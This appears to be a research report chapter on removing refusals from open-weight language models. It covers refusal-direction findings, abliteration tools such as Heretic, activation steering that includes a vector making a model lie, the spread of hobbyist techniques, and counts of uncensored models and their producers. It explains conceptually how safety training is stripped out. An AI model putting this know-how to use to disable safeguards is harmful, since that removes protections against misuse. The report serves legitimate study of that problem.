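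*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports a direction of this kind for refusing. The researchers studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each model, they looked for a direction that separated its activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones, then tested the direction's effect.

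When the researchers prevented a model from using this direction, it stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. They checked the replies for typical refusal phrases, but a model can avoid those phrases and still say nothing useful, so they also used a separate safety model to judge whether the content was harmful. When they added the direction instead, models refused harmless requests. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the direction could switch refusals off and on.

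Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights, without further training. They estimated the cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Most scores on standard tests barely changed, except on a test of truthfulness. They cautioned that other models might work differently and that their method of choosing the direction relied on rules of thumb. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect and did not claim to know what it represented in the model. Hobbyists soon built tools based on the finding.

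### One direction or several?

Later research has not overturned the main result, but the direction found in 2024 may be one of many that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports whole regions of such directions, called "cones", with up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any direction within a cone can make a model refuse more or less.

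Piras and colleagues, in *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), describe refusal as a cluster of closely related directions rather than a set of directions at right angles to one another. They report that suppressing several directions removed refusals more effectively than suppressing one. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found similar redundancy among the units that are enough to make a model refuse. Two ways of picking the most important 1% of units chose sets that overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet either set could produce refusals. This held in all four models tested.

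Models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety, such as missing information or a request for something that software cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. In Gemma 2, the directions for different kinds were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6). But adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more innocent ones in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

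Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or ambiguous, exceeded their abilities or assumed they were human. Many of those refusals are useful, such as asking for the missing half of a question, so anyone counting refusals in an uncensored model needs to separate them from safety refusals. Joad and colleagues could suppress refusals more broadly with a direction drawn from all 11 kinds, which suggests that the kinds have a common core.

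The clearest exception to the 2024 finding is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one candidate direction reversed only 4% of refusals, and removing another reversed none. Removing a third direction stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model's output became incoherent. Refusal in this model seems to be spread across many components, and the paper also reports signs of a similar arrangement in OLMo 3.

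Newer models do not always resist abliteration better than older ones, although the developer of a newer removal method has reported that they are more resistant. Young compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. Young edited every model with a similar amount of automated searching, then used another AI model to count how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. After edits based on directions, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower than their predecessors' to 37 points higher. After edits by the newer method, which adjusts weights by numerical optimisation without first identifying a direction, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

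Most of these differences could have come from variation between runs, and only OLMo's increase under direction-based edits clearly exceeded it. Gemma's apparent increase came from a set of requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. The study is limited because Young ran the newer method only once per model and no person checked the automatic judge. Young also capped the search effort, so the remaining refusals don't show how many a more persistent person would face. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that a later release date or a more complicated internal structure makes refusals safe from removal.

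### How steering works

Steering uses the same kind of internal direction, but adds it to a model's activations as the model runs. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

Someone who wants a more cheerful model can give it pairs of prompts that are identical except that one asks it to act happy and the other asks it to act sad, then record the activation for each prompt. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the happy prompts produce (3, 2) and (4, 1), which average to (3.5, 1.5), and the sad prompts produce (0, 1) and (1, 1), which average to (0.5, 1). Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives the steering vector v = (3, 0.5).

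The program applies it by replacing each activation h with h' = h + a*v, where a sets the strength. If an ordinary prompt produces h = (2, 1), the results are as follows.

| Strength a | New activation h' | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.25) | Among the happy examples |
| -0.5 | (0.5, 0.75) | Close to the sad examples |
| 10 | (32, 6) | Far outside the normal range |

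At a strength of 10, the activation is very different from those the later layers were trained on, so the model may repeat itself or produce nonsense. The second number also changes whenever the first does, because the happy and sad prompts in this example happened to differ in something besides mood, and the vector includes that difference.

In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Theia Vogel asked Mistral-7B what being an AI feels like. The unmodified model replied that it had no feelings. With a happiness vector added, it called being an AI "absolutely fantastic", and with the vector subtracted, it wrote of feeling worthless and unappreciated. Vogel calculated these vectors slightly differently from the average above, by finding the line along which the contrasting activations differ most.

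Vogel also varied the strength of an honesty vector while the model wrote an excuse for being late to work after a party. At -0.3, the excuse was a little sanitised but essentially true. At -1.5, the party became a work event, and at -2, the model wrote that the sky had been green. At 3, the text broke down and the model kept repeating a phrase about a global pandemic.

A written instruction to be untruthful produced a lie much like the one from steering at -1.5, so a prompt can sometimes achieve the same result. Steering gives finer control, since there is no obvious way to ask in words for 20% less dishonesty. Users also find it harder to talk the model out of steered behaviour, because the vector acts on every token. For example, when Vogel applied a vector made for a car dealership's assistant and asked the model for the seventh planet, it answered with the seventh car in the inventory.

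These vectors may not represent exactly what their labels suggest. Vogel's "honesty" vector also changed whether the model treated someone else's intentions as honest, and a vector for self-awareness made it produce text about human emotions. Arditi and colleagues' caution about what the refusal direction represents also applies to the vectors labelled "cheerfulness" and "honesty".

### From GPT-2 to llama.cpp

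Researchers demonstrated activation addition, an early form of steering, in May 2023 on GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In October, a group that included members of the Center for AI Safety published a broader set of methods called representation engineering, along with their code. They were mostly interested in safety, such as detecting whether a model was seeking power. Early in 2024, Vogel turned the idea into repeng, a small software library that could make a steering vector in about a minute. Willison (2024) recommended Vogel's "delightfully clear explanation" to his readers on 18 February.

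Hobbyists started sharing vectors almost at once. In March 2024, trollkotze posted *miqu-control-vectors* on Hugging Face, which contained vectors for a model called Miqu, a file of emotion prompts, and modified versions of repeng and llama.cpp to run the vectors. The llama.cpp project added its own support for applying vectors, and a tool for making them, *cvector-generator*, followed on 15 June 2024, according to the tool's history. People then no longer needed a separate research library. The tool was still part of llama.cpp in 2026.

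Steering remained uncommon even after tools for it were available. In December 2024, a user asked for a way to load steering vectors and adjust their strength while llama.cpp's server was running, as people could already do with adapters. The *Feature Request* (2024) drew two comments and four reactions, a small response for a project with more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. This may be partly because a prompt is usually good enough. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have, and for a long time the models that people could run at home were much weaker than commercial ones.

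Interest in steering picked up in May 2026. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, had released DwarfStar 4, a program for running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory. He wrote that it was the first local model he had used for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT, and that steering let him use it "with more freedom". He did not explain what that meant, though it may include fewer refusals. Goedecke notes in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that DwarfStar 4 has rudimentary steering built in, and argues that a good enough local model makes steering practical for many engineers to try for the first time. Both are enthusiasts writing about one program, so their accounts are evidence that steering is in use again, but not of how widely.

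### Cost, reversibility and what people share

| Technique | Cost in a documented case | How to undo it | What the maker must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 26 hours on four data-centre processors, for 7 billion weights | Detach the adapter, or return to the original model | Whole weights or an adapter |
| Abliteration | Under $5, for 70 billion weights | Return to the original model | Usually whole weights |
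| Steering | About a minute, for 7 billion weights | Set the strength to zero | A very small vector file |

The cost figures come from Hartford, Arditi and colleagues, and Vogel. They aren't strictly comparable, because Hartford was teaching a base model to hold a conversation as well as leaving out refusals, while the other two started with finished chat models. The gap is still large enough to explain much of why abliteration and steering appeal to people without data-centre hardware.

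File sizes differ even more. Young lists 65.5 gigabytes for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, before quantisation. An adapter is smaller because it stores the changes in compressed form. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains nearly 17 million numbers, but a typical adapter might represent the changes to it with two blocks of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers. A steering vector has only one list of numbers per layer. For Mistral-7B, 31 lists of 4,096 numbers take up about half a megabyte.

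Abliteration changes the weights simply enough for an adapter to store the edit. Young's software stored each edit as an adapter while it searched, then merged the best one into a full copy of the model for release. A full copy is more convenient for users, who can quantise it and run it in any program that supports the original model. It is also fixed, with no setting to bring the refusals back. Someone who downloads a steering vector can turn it up, down or off between replies, but needs the model it was made for and software that supports steering vectors. A vector from an unrelated model is useless, for the same reason that averaging unrelated models fails.

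## How does a technique travel from a paper to thousands of models?

Abliteration took about a year and a half to go from a research finding to a program that people could run without knowing how it worked. Its spread is easy to trace because most of the people involved published dated work and credited their predecessors. Other techniques have spread in the opposite direction, from hobbyists' forum posts to academic papers and large developers' models.

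### From a forum post to Heretic

The researchers who found the refusal direction wanted to understand refusals, not to help people remove them. They were in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers. They first looked for the individual parts of a model that produce refusals, but learned little from them and looked for a direction instead. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) announced the result on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. The next day, after discussion in the comments, they added a section separating what was new from what others had already shown.

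The post linked to a demonstration notebook, a page of code that runs in a web browser. People could now try the method without having to find the direction on their own or gather the data and computing power for fine-tuning. They still had to understand the research well enough to adapt the code to another model.

The researchers also discussed whether they should publish a new way round safety training. They argued that publishing added no risk, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply and the base models, which had no safety training, were already public. They hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage sturdier safety training. They were right that people could already remove refusals, but they left out of this argument how many people would bother. That depends on how much skill and money the job takes, and later tools greatly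 reduced the skill needed.

Hobbyists began using the technique before the full paper was published. In May 2024, a user called FailSpy started uploading edited versions of Llama 3 and coined the word "abliterated" to distinguish them from models that people had uncensored by fine-tuning. The word combines "ablate", the researchers' term for deleting the direction, with "obliterate". FailSpy also packaged the method as a software library, so people producing these models no longer had to write their own code. People who only wanted to use such a model didn't need to know anything about the method.

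On 13 June, Labonne (2024) followed with a tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. He called refusals crucial for preventing misuse but complained that they made Llama 3 less flexible, then explained the technique and supplied code. Readers could now skip the original research, though they still had to run the code and judge the results. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reached the preprint server arXiv on 17 June, after hobbyists had already adopted the technique.

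In 2025, Jim Lai, who posts as grimjim, published two refinements on Hugging Face's blog, called "projected abliteration" and "norm-preserving biprojected abliteration". Both are meant to do less damage to the rest of the model. On their own, the posts were harder to follow than Labonne's tutorial. Once toolmakers adopted the refinements, beginners could benefit from them without learning what they were.

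Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's Heretic removed most of the remaining need for expertise. Producers had been deciding by hand how to edit each model. Heretic automatically tries many edits and looks for ones that leave few refusals and a low KL divergence from the original. Weidmann wrote in the project's README that users don't need to understand a model's internals, only how to run a command-line program. He compared Heretic's output with two abliterated versions of the same Google model by experienced producers. Each of the three refused 3 of 100 harmful requests, but Heretic's had a KL divergence of 0.16, compared with 0.45 and 1.04 for the others. This was the developer's own test on one model, so it is only modest evidence that the program can replace an expert.

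Accounts of when Heretic came out differ by about two months. According to Ecosyste.ms, Weidmann created the GitHub repository on 21 September 2025, and it had one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) on 30 September. But *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a report from the security company 10a Labs, found no Heretic models on Hugging Face in October and 132 in November. The gap arose because hardly anyone knew about the code until Weidmann announced the program on r/LocalLLaMA in mid-November. November is therefore the better starting date for measuring its spread. The sharp rise in output that followed is covered below.

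Heretic mainly reduced the amount of judgement a beginner needed to get a good result, and some descriptions exaggerate how much changed in November 2025. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, uncensoring a model before then required working knowledge of its internals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in the report carried by WYSU that it had been a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. But FailSpy's library and Labonne's tutorial had been available since mid-2024, and Weidmann listed six earlier public tools, including one that Labonne had named AutoAbliteration. The claim about the laptop is also doubtful, at least for larger models. In Weidmann's example, a model with 8 billion weights took about 45 minutes on a powerful gaming graphics card.

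In his README, Weidmann credited Arditi and colleagues' paper, Labonne's tutorial and both of Lai's posts. The surviving copy dates from around mid-2026, so he may have adopted Lai's ideas after the first release. He died in late November 2026, the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal (2026) reported. Heretic had other contributors by then, and its open-source licence allows anyone to continue the work.

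By then the technique had also returned to academic research. Young used Heretic to run the November 2026 comparison of older and newer models. Some of the methods were documented only in blog posts and proposed code changes on GitHub, so Young cited those and labelled them as unreviewed.

### Longer context, from role-play to DeepSeek

Hobbyists have also invented techniques that researchers and companies later adopted. The clearest example is a way to extend context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The original LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so the beginning of a long role-play soon fell outside its limit. In June 2023, a hobbyist called kaiokendev extended the limit to about 8,000 tokens for SuperHOT, an adapter for writing sexual fiction.

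LLaMA tracks word order by grouping some of the numbers that represent a token into pairs, treating each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotating the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pairs that rotate quickly help the model distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slower pairs help with distant ones. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn, so it completed less than 4% of a turn in the 2,048-token sequences used for training. At position 8,000 it reaches 15%, an angle that never occurred in training, and the output breaks down.

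SuperHOT's solution was to divide every position by four, so that the model handles token 8,000 as if it were token 2,000. Some further training helps the model adjust to the closer spacing. Researchers at Meta published the same idea as "position interpolation" on 27 June 2023 and acknowledged SuperHOT as concurrent work.

Dividing the positions makes neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish, because the fast pairs turn only a quarter as far between one token and the next. At the end of June, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a remedy, NTK-aware scaling, on r/LocalLLaMA. It is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. In LLaMA, pair number i, counting from 0 to 63, turns by 10,000^(-i/64) radians per token. The remedy replaces 10,000 with a larger number, about 40,900 for a fourfold extension. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns at a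 quarter of its original speed, and the rest slow down by amounts in between.

| Tokens needed for one full turn | Original | Positions divided by four | NTK-aware scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair (i = 0) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Middle pair (i = 32) | 628 | 2,513 | 1,270 |
| Slowest pair (i = 63) | 54,000 | 218,000 | 218,000 |

According to bloc97, this worked on existing models without any fine-tuning and with little loss of accuracy. Another forum member, emozilla, soon posted a version that adjusts the scaling as the text gets longer. Bowen Peng (bloc97) and Jeffrey Quesnelle (emozilla) then wrote the YaRN paper with two co-authors and published it on 31 August 2023, about two months after their forum posts. YaRN fully stretches the slow pairs, partly stretches those in the middle and leaves the fast ones unchanged. It also adjusts how sharply the model concentrates on particular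 tokens. The paper reported that YaRN needed a tenth as much training text as earlier methods.

Large developers adopted YaRN. DeepSeek used it to extend the context window of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. OpenAI used it in its gpt-oss open-weight models, released in August 2025. Both companies name YaRN in their technical documents, so the influence of hobbyists is much clearer than it is for the companies that stacked layers.

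### Min-p, and what popularity proves

The history of min-p is less reassuring. Min-p is a sampling method, a rule for picking the next token from the probabilities a model calculates. Always picking the most likely token tends to produce dull, repetitive text, but allowing any token to be picked sometimes produces nonsense. An older method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, and discards the rest.

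In autumn 2023, a hobbyist called kalomaze proposed min-p, a cut-off that depends on how confident the model is. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is one tenth and the top token has a probability of 90%, the other tokens need at least 9%, and probably none will reach it. If the top token has only 20%, any token with at least 2% is kept. The method should therefore allow variety where a sentence could continue in many ways, but not where only one word makes sense.

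Fiction writers liked the idea, and llama.cpp and other popular programs added it. In July 2024, a group led by Minh Nguyen described it in a paper that reported better quality and diversity than older methods. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2025. It was the 18th-highest-scoring submission and among the small share chosen for a talk.

Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch then published a critique of the evidence for min-p in June 2025. They found that the human evaluation had left out data and misapplied statistical tests. In their reanalysis, people did not rate min-p's output as better or more diverse. Its advantage on standard tests also disappeared when the critics tuned the rival methods as much. Nguyen's group responded with a new human evaluation, which the critics read as further evidence that min-p was no improvement.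 The original paper had also cited min-p's popularity in its favour, pointing to 49,000 GitHub repositories with a combined 1.1 million stars. The group withdrew those figures after the critics challenged them.

This shows that a technique can go from a hobbyist's proposal to a leading conference without good evidence that it beats what came before. Min-p may still be no worse than the alternatives, and it takes almost no effort to offer. Hobbyists can easily tell whether a longer context works, because a model without it produces gibberish after a few thousand tokens. Removing refusals has a similarly obvious effect. Better prose is largely a matter of taste, and a user who has just turned on a new setting may well see an improvement that isn't there. Popularity is therefore better evidence that a method extends context or removes refusals than that it improves prose.

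Some people work on more than one of these techniques. Before he wrote Heretic, Weidmann designed two sampling methods meant to make models' prose less repetitive and less predictable.

### How unfinished work attracts help

Lee and colleagues found a pattern on r/LocalLLaMA that fits much of this history. Someone posts useful but incomplete work, and other members point out what is missing, suggest improvements and praise whoever makes them. If a problem keeps recurring, someone takes ongoing responsibility for it.

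One example is WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model whose maker also devised a new way to train it. The maker couldn't afford to train larger versions and didn't offer quantised ones. Commenters quickly asked for other sizes, and several members donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, which they shared in quantised form. The community's habit of finishing each other's work extended to safety training, as Hartford also made an uncensored version.

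A member can take on a lasting role by building a tool that others need. New versions of llama.cpp often ran faster but could no longer open older model files, and users complained. An experienced member made a separate version, KoboldCpp, that put stability first. Members also backed a new standard file format, GGUF, to keep the problem from recurring. In another case, commenters discussed how to test systems that look up documents before answering, and one of them later built a toolkit for this called AutoRAG.

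Encouragement sometimes persuaded people to share more. The developers of two projects, a phone app for running models called PocketPal and a home-made voice assistant, kept their code private at first but published it after members showed strong interest. When members accused someone of choosing only flattering test results, the poster usually ran more tests or released an improved model.

Abliteration developed in much the same way, although it began outside the forum. FailSpy wrote a library because the researchers' demonstration was awkward to apply to other models. Lai worked on reducing the damage that editing did to models' abilities. Weidmann automated the search for good results, which had taken skill and patience. They didn't need to coordinate, since each could start from what was already public.

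Lee and colleagues' evidence shows that this happens, but not how often. The 79 posts they read for this part of the study came from much-discussed threads, so models that drew no replies had almost no chance of being included, and there may be far more of those models. Participation was also uneven. The 5,647 people in the full sample wrote an average of 2.6 comments, but at least half wrote only one, so a small group probably wrote most of the comments.

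The study relates its findings to the work of Eric von Hippel, an MIT economist who studies innovation by users. Von Hippel argued that people can develop new products without a manufacturer organising them if they have strong reasons to solve their own problems, choose to reveal their solutions, and can share them cheaply. Open-source software meets all three conditions, and so did context extension. Role-players wanted longer stories, published their methods on a forum, and needed to share only a few lines of code or a small adapter. The theory also helps explain why they acted so early, since they ran into the 2,048-token limit every day.

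The theory fits open-weight models less well because an open-source programmer can write a useful program from nothing, whereas hobbyists depend on somebody else to pay for the original training. They can innovate independently only after a model is released. One forum member said that making a good model was "no longer something that can be done in a garage". Another thought there would be less than half as many interesting projects without Meta's releases. Hobbyists also don't always share on good terms, as the dispute over copied code described below shows.

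Techniques tend to outlast the models that people first use them on. Lee and colleagues found that members especially valued tools that worked with many models, since any one model soon becomes obsolete. Such tools can affect how refusal removal spreads. The first abliterated model required a research finding and new code, but a producer may need only an existing program to modify a newly released model of a familiar design.

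### What researchers cannot see

This history relies on public posts, papers and repositories, but much of what hobbyists do leaves no such record. For example, Heretic's README links to a Discord server, and private chat groups are even harder to study. Lee and colleagues used only public Reddit posts.

Chinese platforms are another large gap. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* used Chinese and Japanese search terms, but only on Hugging Face and GitHub. Models shared on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, or through WeChat and QQ groups would not appear in its figures. Since many modified models start from Chinese ones, some techniques may have spread in Chinese before anyone described them in English. Anyone relying on English-language sources would then credit the wrong inventor and date the technique too late.

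Even on Hugging Face, researchers see only what people choose to publish and leave online. Heretic users can keep a finished model on their own machine instead of uploading it, so the absence of Heretic models in October 2025 doesn't prove that nobody was using the program. Repositories also disappear. One of the three busiest redistributors in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* had more than 900 repackaged uncensored models when 10a Labs collected its data, but none of those models are still on the site.

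A technique's publication date is the latest possible date that people began using it, and some may have used it privately for weeks or months before. The documented cases are also biased towards success, because hobbyists rarely write up ideas they tried and dropped. A company that borrows a method from a forum may never mention where it came from.

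## How many refusal-removed models are there, and who makes them?

Researchers can count only the models that hobbyists publish. By early March 2026, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* had identified about 3,500 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. Other totals range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000. Much of the difference comes from counting repackaged copies, and the rest comes from differences in search terms, dates and definitions of "uncensored".

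Three studies describe their methods in enough detail to compare. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* both used AI to sort search results, while Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used keywords and filters. Journalists have published simpler tallies. NPR's report, carried by WYSU, gives a figure for abliterated models only, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives one for models with any of three labels. An online catalogue of "abliterated" models also updates hourly.

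| Source | Data up to | Total | What the total includes | Without repackaged copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 1 July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | About 2,950 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models matching keywords such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | Roughly 4,000 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Early March 2026 | 12,360 | Models published since January 2024, plus 178 datasets | About 4,000, including 547 merges |
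| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | Not given |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Not given |
| Online catalogue | Updated hourly | Over 15,000 | Abliterated models, defined broadly enough to include fine-tuned ones | Not given |

The last column is a rough calculation from the studies' figures. Three-quarters of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* are compressed copies of other models. At least 4,609 of Sokhansanj's repositories contain files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, and most of those are presumably copies too. Without the copies, each of the three studies has between 3,000 and 4,000 models.

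The studies agree partly by luck, because they cover different periods and define their subject differently. About 1,500 of the 3,471 originals in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* appeared after Heretic became popular in November 2025, by which time the other two studies had stopped collecting data. Some of the 3,471 originals are also based on the same model. If ten people abliterate the same Llama model and each publishes the result, the paper counts ten originals.

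### How the studies decided what to count

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* uses the most elaborate method. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 well-known models. They added models from a directory and from uncensored chat services, for a total of 17,104 candidates. They drew a network connecting each model to the models and datasets its maker had used. Software turned each description into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a neural network combined a model's list with those of its neighbours to estimate whether the model was uncensored. This can identify an uncensored model whose card doesn't mention refusals but lists a training dataset full of harmful text.

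The researchers trained and tested the network on 2,436 models, half of them uncensored. It labelled about 99% correctly, compared with 74% for keyword matching and 85% for the language model Llama 3.3 when it read the descriptions. But the "correct" labels also came from descriptions, so these scores measure agreement with what makers wrote about their models, which may differ from how the models behave. The researchers also put harmful questions to 84 of the models they had classed as uncensored. They considered all 84 confirmed, although the models answered only 69% of the questions on average.

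A larger problem is that the study counts any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on its list is the original Mistral 7B, an ordinary base model. The top ten also includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, text generators that predate ChatGPT. Seven official releases from the company Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of downloads in the study. Its download figures are therefore a poor measure of how popular hobbyist-modified models are.

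The date the study gives for the first 36 uncensored models, 2 March 2022, is also an artefact. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) explains that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on that day and assigned the same date to everything already on the site.

Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and model cards for 18 terms, then filtered out image generators, speech recognizers and other models that aren't text generators. Some terms are ambiguous. A model tagged "roleplay" may refuse as readily as any other, and "unlock" may have nothing to do with refusals. The search also missed any model whose maker used none of the terms. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models and found that most complied with far more unsafe requests than unmodified ones. But he had picked those 20 partly because they looked modified, so his results can't be used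 to estimate how many of the other 8,588 are false matches.

10a Labs searched with 55 terms and also collected everything published by 15 producers already known to be prolific. GPT-5 then discarded 30% of the 17,727 candidates as false matches and sorted the rest into originals, repackaged copies, merges and harmful datasets. No person checked a sample of its decisions, so the error rate is unknown. Llama 3.3 scored 85% on a similar task, which is a reason for caution, although GPT-5 is a much stronger model and probably did better. The search was also more likely to miss models from obscure accounts than from the 15 chosen producers, which could make production look more concentrated than it is.

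NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. It took the 2026 figure from Hugging Face's listings, which normally include quantised copies, so the tenfold rise doesn't necessarily mean that ten times as many people were abliterating models. NPR also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods.

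That would be a quick reversal. In mid-2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and only 548 made by abliteration, with compressed copies counted separately. Heretic is a plausible reason for the change. But the change may be smaller than it looks, because producers often put "abliterated" in a model's name, while fine-tuned models are harder to recognise. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique used for 21% of its originals.

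Labels are a poor way to count these models, because nobody has to tag a model as uncensored and people who repackage one may not copy its tags. Stokel-Walker's count covers three labels, yet it is barely half of what 10a Labs found four months earlier.

For most purposes, 3,471 is the most useful of these figures because it comes closest to counting separate acts of removing refusals. It also depends most on GPT-5's unchecked classifications, because GPT-5 was used to distinguish originals from copies as well as to identify uncensored models.

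### Producers and redistributors

The people who make uncensored models are mostly not the ones who make them easy to run. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, who publish the modified models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who repackage them. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute, so about 250 accounts do both and about 1,800 accounts are involved altogether. The number of people could be higher or lower, since some accounts belong to teams and one person can have several accounts.

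Of the 1,055 producers, 61% had published only one uncensored model, while 22 made 31% of the originals. One of these 22, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, most of them based on Chinese models. Another used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. A third has been fine-tuning models on data without refusals since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic was released.

People who use Heretic are more likely to publish more than one model than people who use fine-tuning. About 49% of Heretic's users had published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning, even though Heretic's users had had less than five months to publish a second. The most likely explanation is that Heretic takes less effort, since every fine-tuned model needs its own round of training and models made with Heretic do not.

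Redistributors exist because producers often upload a model only at full size, which is too large for many home graphics cards. Redistributors quantise the model and convert it into the formats that popular programs read. One reason a model has several copies is that a file made for an Apple laptop may be useless to someone with an Nvidia card.

This work is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies:

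- **mradermacher:** 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. The account describes itself as a team and runs a partly automated process. It takes public requests, and had accumulated about 3,000 discussions.
- **Triangle104:** 936 copies, or 11%. It picked models whose names or descriptions contained words linked to uncensoring.
- **A student developer's account:** 364 copies, or 4%, out of more than 26,000 models of all kinds.

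The student developer is affiliated with "Team mradermacher", so one loose team accounts for about 40% of the copies. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers.

It is less clear how much these accounts specialise. According to the study, uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of the student's. But 364 is only 1.4% of 26,000, so the percentages may refer to the repositories the search found rather than everything the accounts published. For the student, at least, uncensored models seem to be a by-product of converting nearly everything.

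There are on average 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but the number varies widely between producers. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two. The true overall average is probably a little lower than 2.4, because the 8,164 copies may include copies of merges and of models published before 2024, which aren't counted among the 3,471 originals. Copies also affect whether a platform can take a model down, which a later section discusses.

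Most producers are hobbyists, but companies take part as well. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from Eric Hartford, creator of the Dolphin series. Once it was public, hobbyists repackaged it 73 times, as they do with amateurs' models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also describes companies that publish their own models for offensive cybersecurity.

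### Why downloads are not users

Downloads are even more concentrated than repackaging. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of models from 1,303 accounts. The top five accounts received 60.6% of them, the top ten 76.8% and the top 20 85.8%. mradermacher alone had 21.5%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 of them. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and describes the figure as a share of models.)

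For comparison, the ten most downloaded developers on all of Hugging Face had about 53% of downloads in the year to August 2025, based on Longpre and colleagues' figures for new models. Downloads of uncensored models therefore seem to be concentrated among fewer accounts than downloads of open-weight models generally. The two studies count downloads differently, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

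Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and doesn't publish how many different users made them, so 43.1 million downloads doesn't mean anything like 43.1 million people. Someone who rents a fresh cloud computer each day may download the same model every time. Someone else may try four sizes of a model before finding one that fits, or download a dozen models and keep none.

Software downloads models too. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose automated tests kept downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone was using. To limit such effects, they counted at most one download per user per day, as well as discounting older models. Sokhansanj had only the public totals, so he could not make these corrections.

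Download counts can also understate use. Sokhansanj had no figures for 837 repositories, almost a tenth of the total. A service can also download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. Muah.AI, the role-play company that ran two renamed community models, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. Sokhansanj thought this kind of use was rare, because in October 2025 he found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter is aimed at developers, and specialised role-play sites don't necessarily buy their models there. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from other leading hosting platforms, which 33% of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had reached.

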